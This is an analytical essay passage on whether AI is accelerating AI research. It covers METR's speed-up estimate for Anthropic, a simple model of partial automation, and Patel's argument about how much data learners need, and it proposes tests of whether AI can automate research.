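Earlier that month, METR had also studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate was that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

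Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report for Epoch AI, concludes from the early results of a new test that AI cannot yet automate the work. Both can be right about the present. If AI does a share p of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research goes faster by a factor of

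1 / (1 − p)

AI would therefore double the speed of research by doing half the work. It might still be unable to do the other half, and if p never rose above one-half, research could never go more than twice as fast.

### Whether learners that need so much data can automate research

In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that companies can teach models common tasks by collecting enough examples, but that some jobs, including software engineering, regularly bring up problems that are unlike any in the training data and can't be trained for in advance. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

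He also gives the reply that it would make no sense to train a person who had to read every public program on the internet before becoming a competent programmer, because that person could work on only one project at a time. A model can use its training in billions of sessions, so even extremely inefficient training can be worthwhile.

The reply works best for skills that many people need. If teaching a model a skill costs $100 million, each use costs ten cents when the skill is used a billion times, but $100,000 when a thousand specialists each need it once. Research can still rely on widely needed skills, because a problem nobody has solved before doesn't always require a new skill. OpenAI's model solved open problems in mathematics although it could not have trained on their solutions, and a skill such as finding the error in an experiment is useful in thousands of projects.

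So the disagreement is about how often research requires a skill the model lacks, and how easily the model can learn it. A model can learn a lot from its prompt, or from notes it keeps in files. If it has to learn by trial and error, the time and money each trial takes matter. A learner that needs a thousand attempts where a person needs ten can easily make up the difference in mathematics, where an attempt costs a few dollars of computing, but not in biology, where each attempt may take a month. AI research has both small experiments that an agent can run in large numbers and full-sized training runs that even the richest companies can't repeat very often.

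According to Patel, the companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers find a way to learn from less data. For this to work, current models would only have to solve that one problem with the skills they have or can acquire, not be able to learn every job. Patel left whether they can solve it for a later essay.

The clearest evidence for the companies' plan would be an AI system that found a far more data-efficient way to train models, with people contributing little beyond the goal. A slower test could give AI agents and new graduate students the same papers and equipment, and six months to work with a laboratory technique invented after the model's training data ended. Experts could then judge the results without knowing who produced them. Patel's doubt would look justified if the agents needed examples from hundreds of specialists before they could compete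 with the students.

Companies could already publish how much expert data they buy for each new skill. If the amount falls sharply as models learn more skills, the models are probably acquiring a general ability to do research. If it stays about the same, they are more likely to be learning one skill at a time. METR's test-design task could also provide evidence of a general ability, if a model designed tests that the staff wanted to use without having been trained on thousands of earlier designs.
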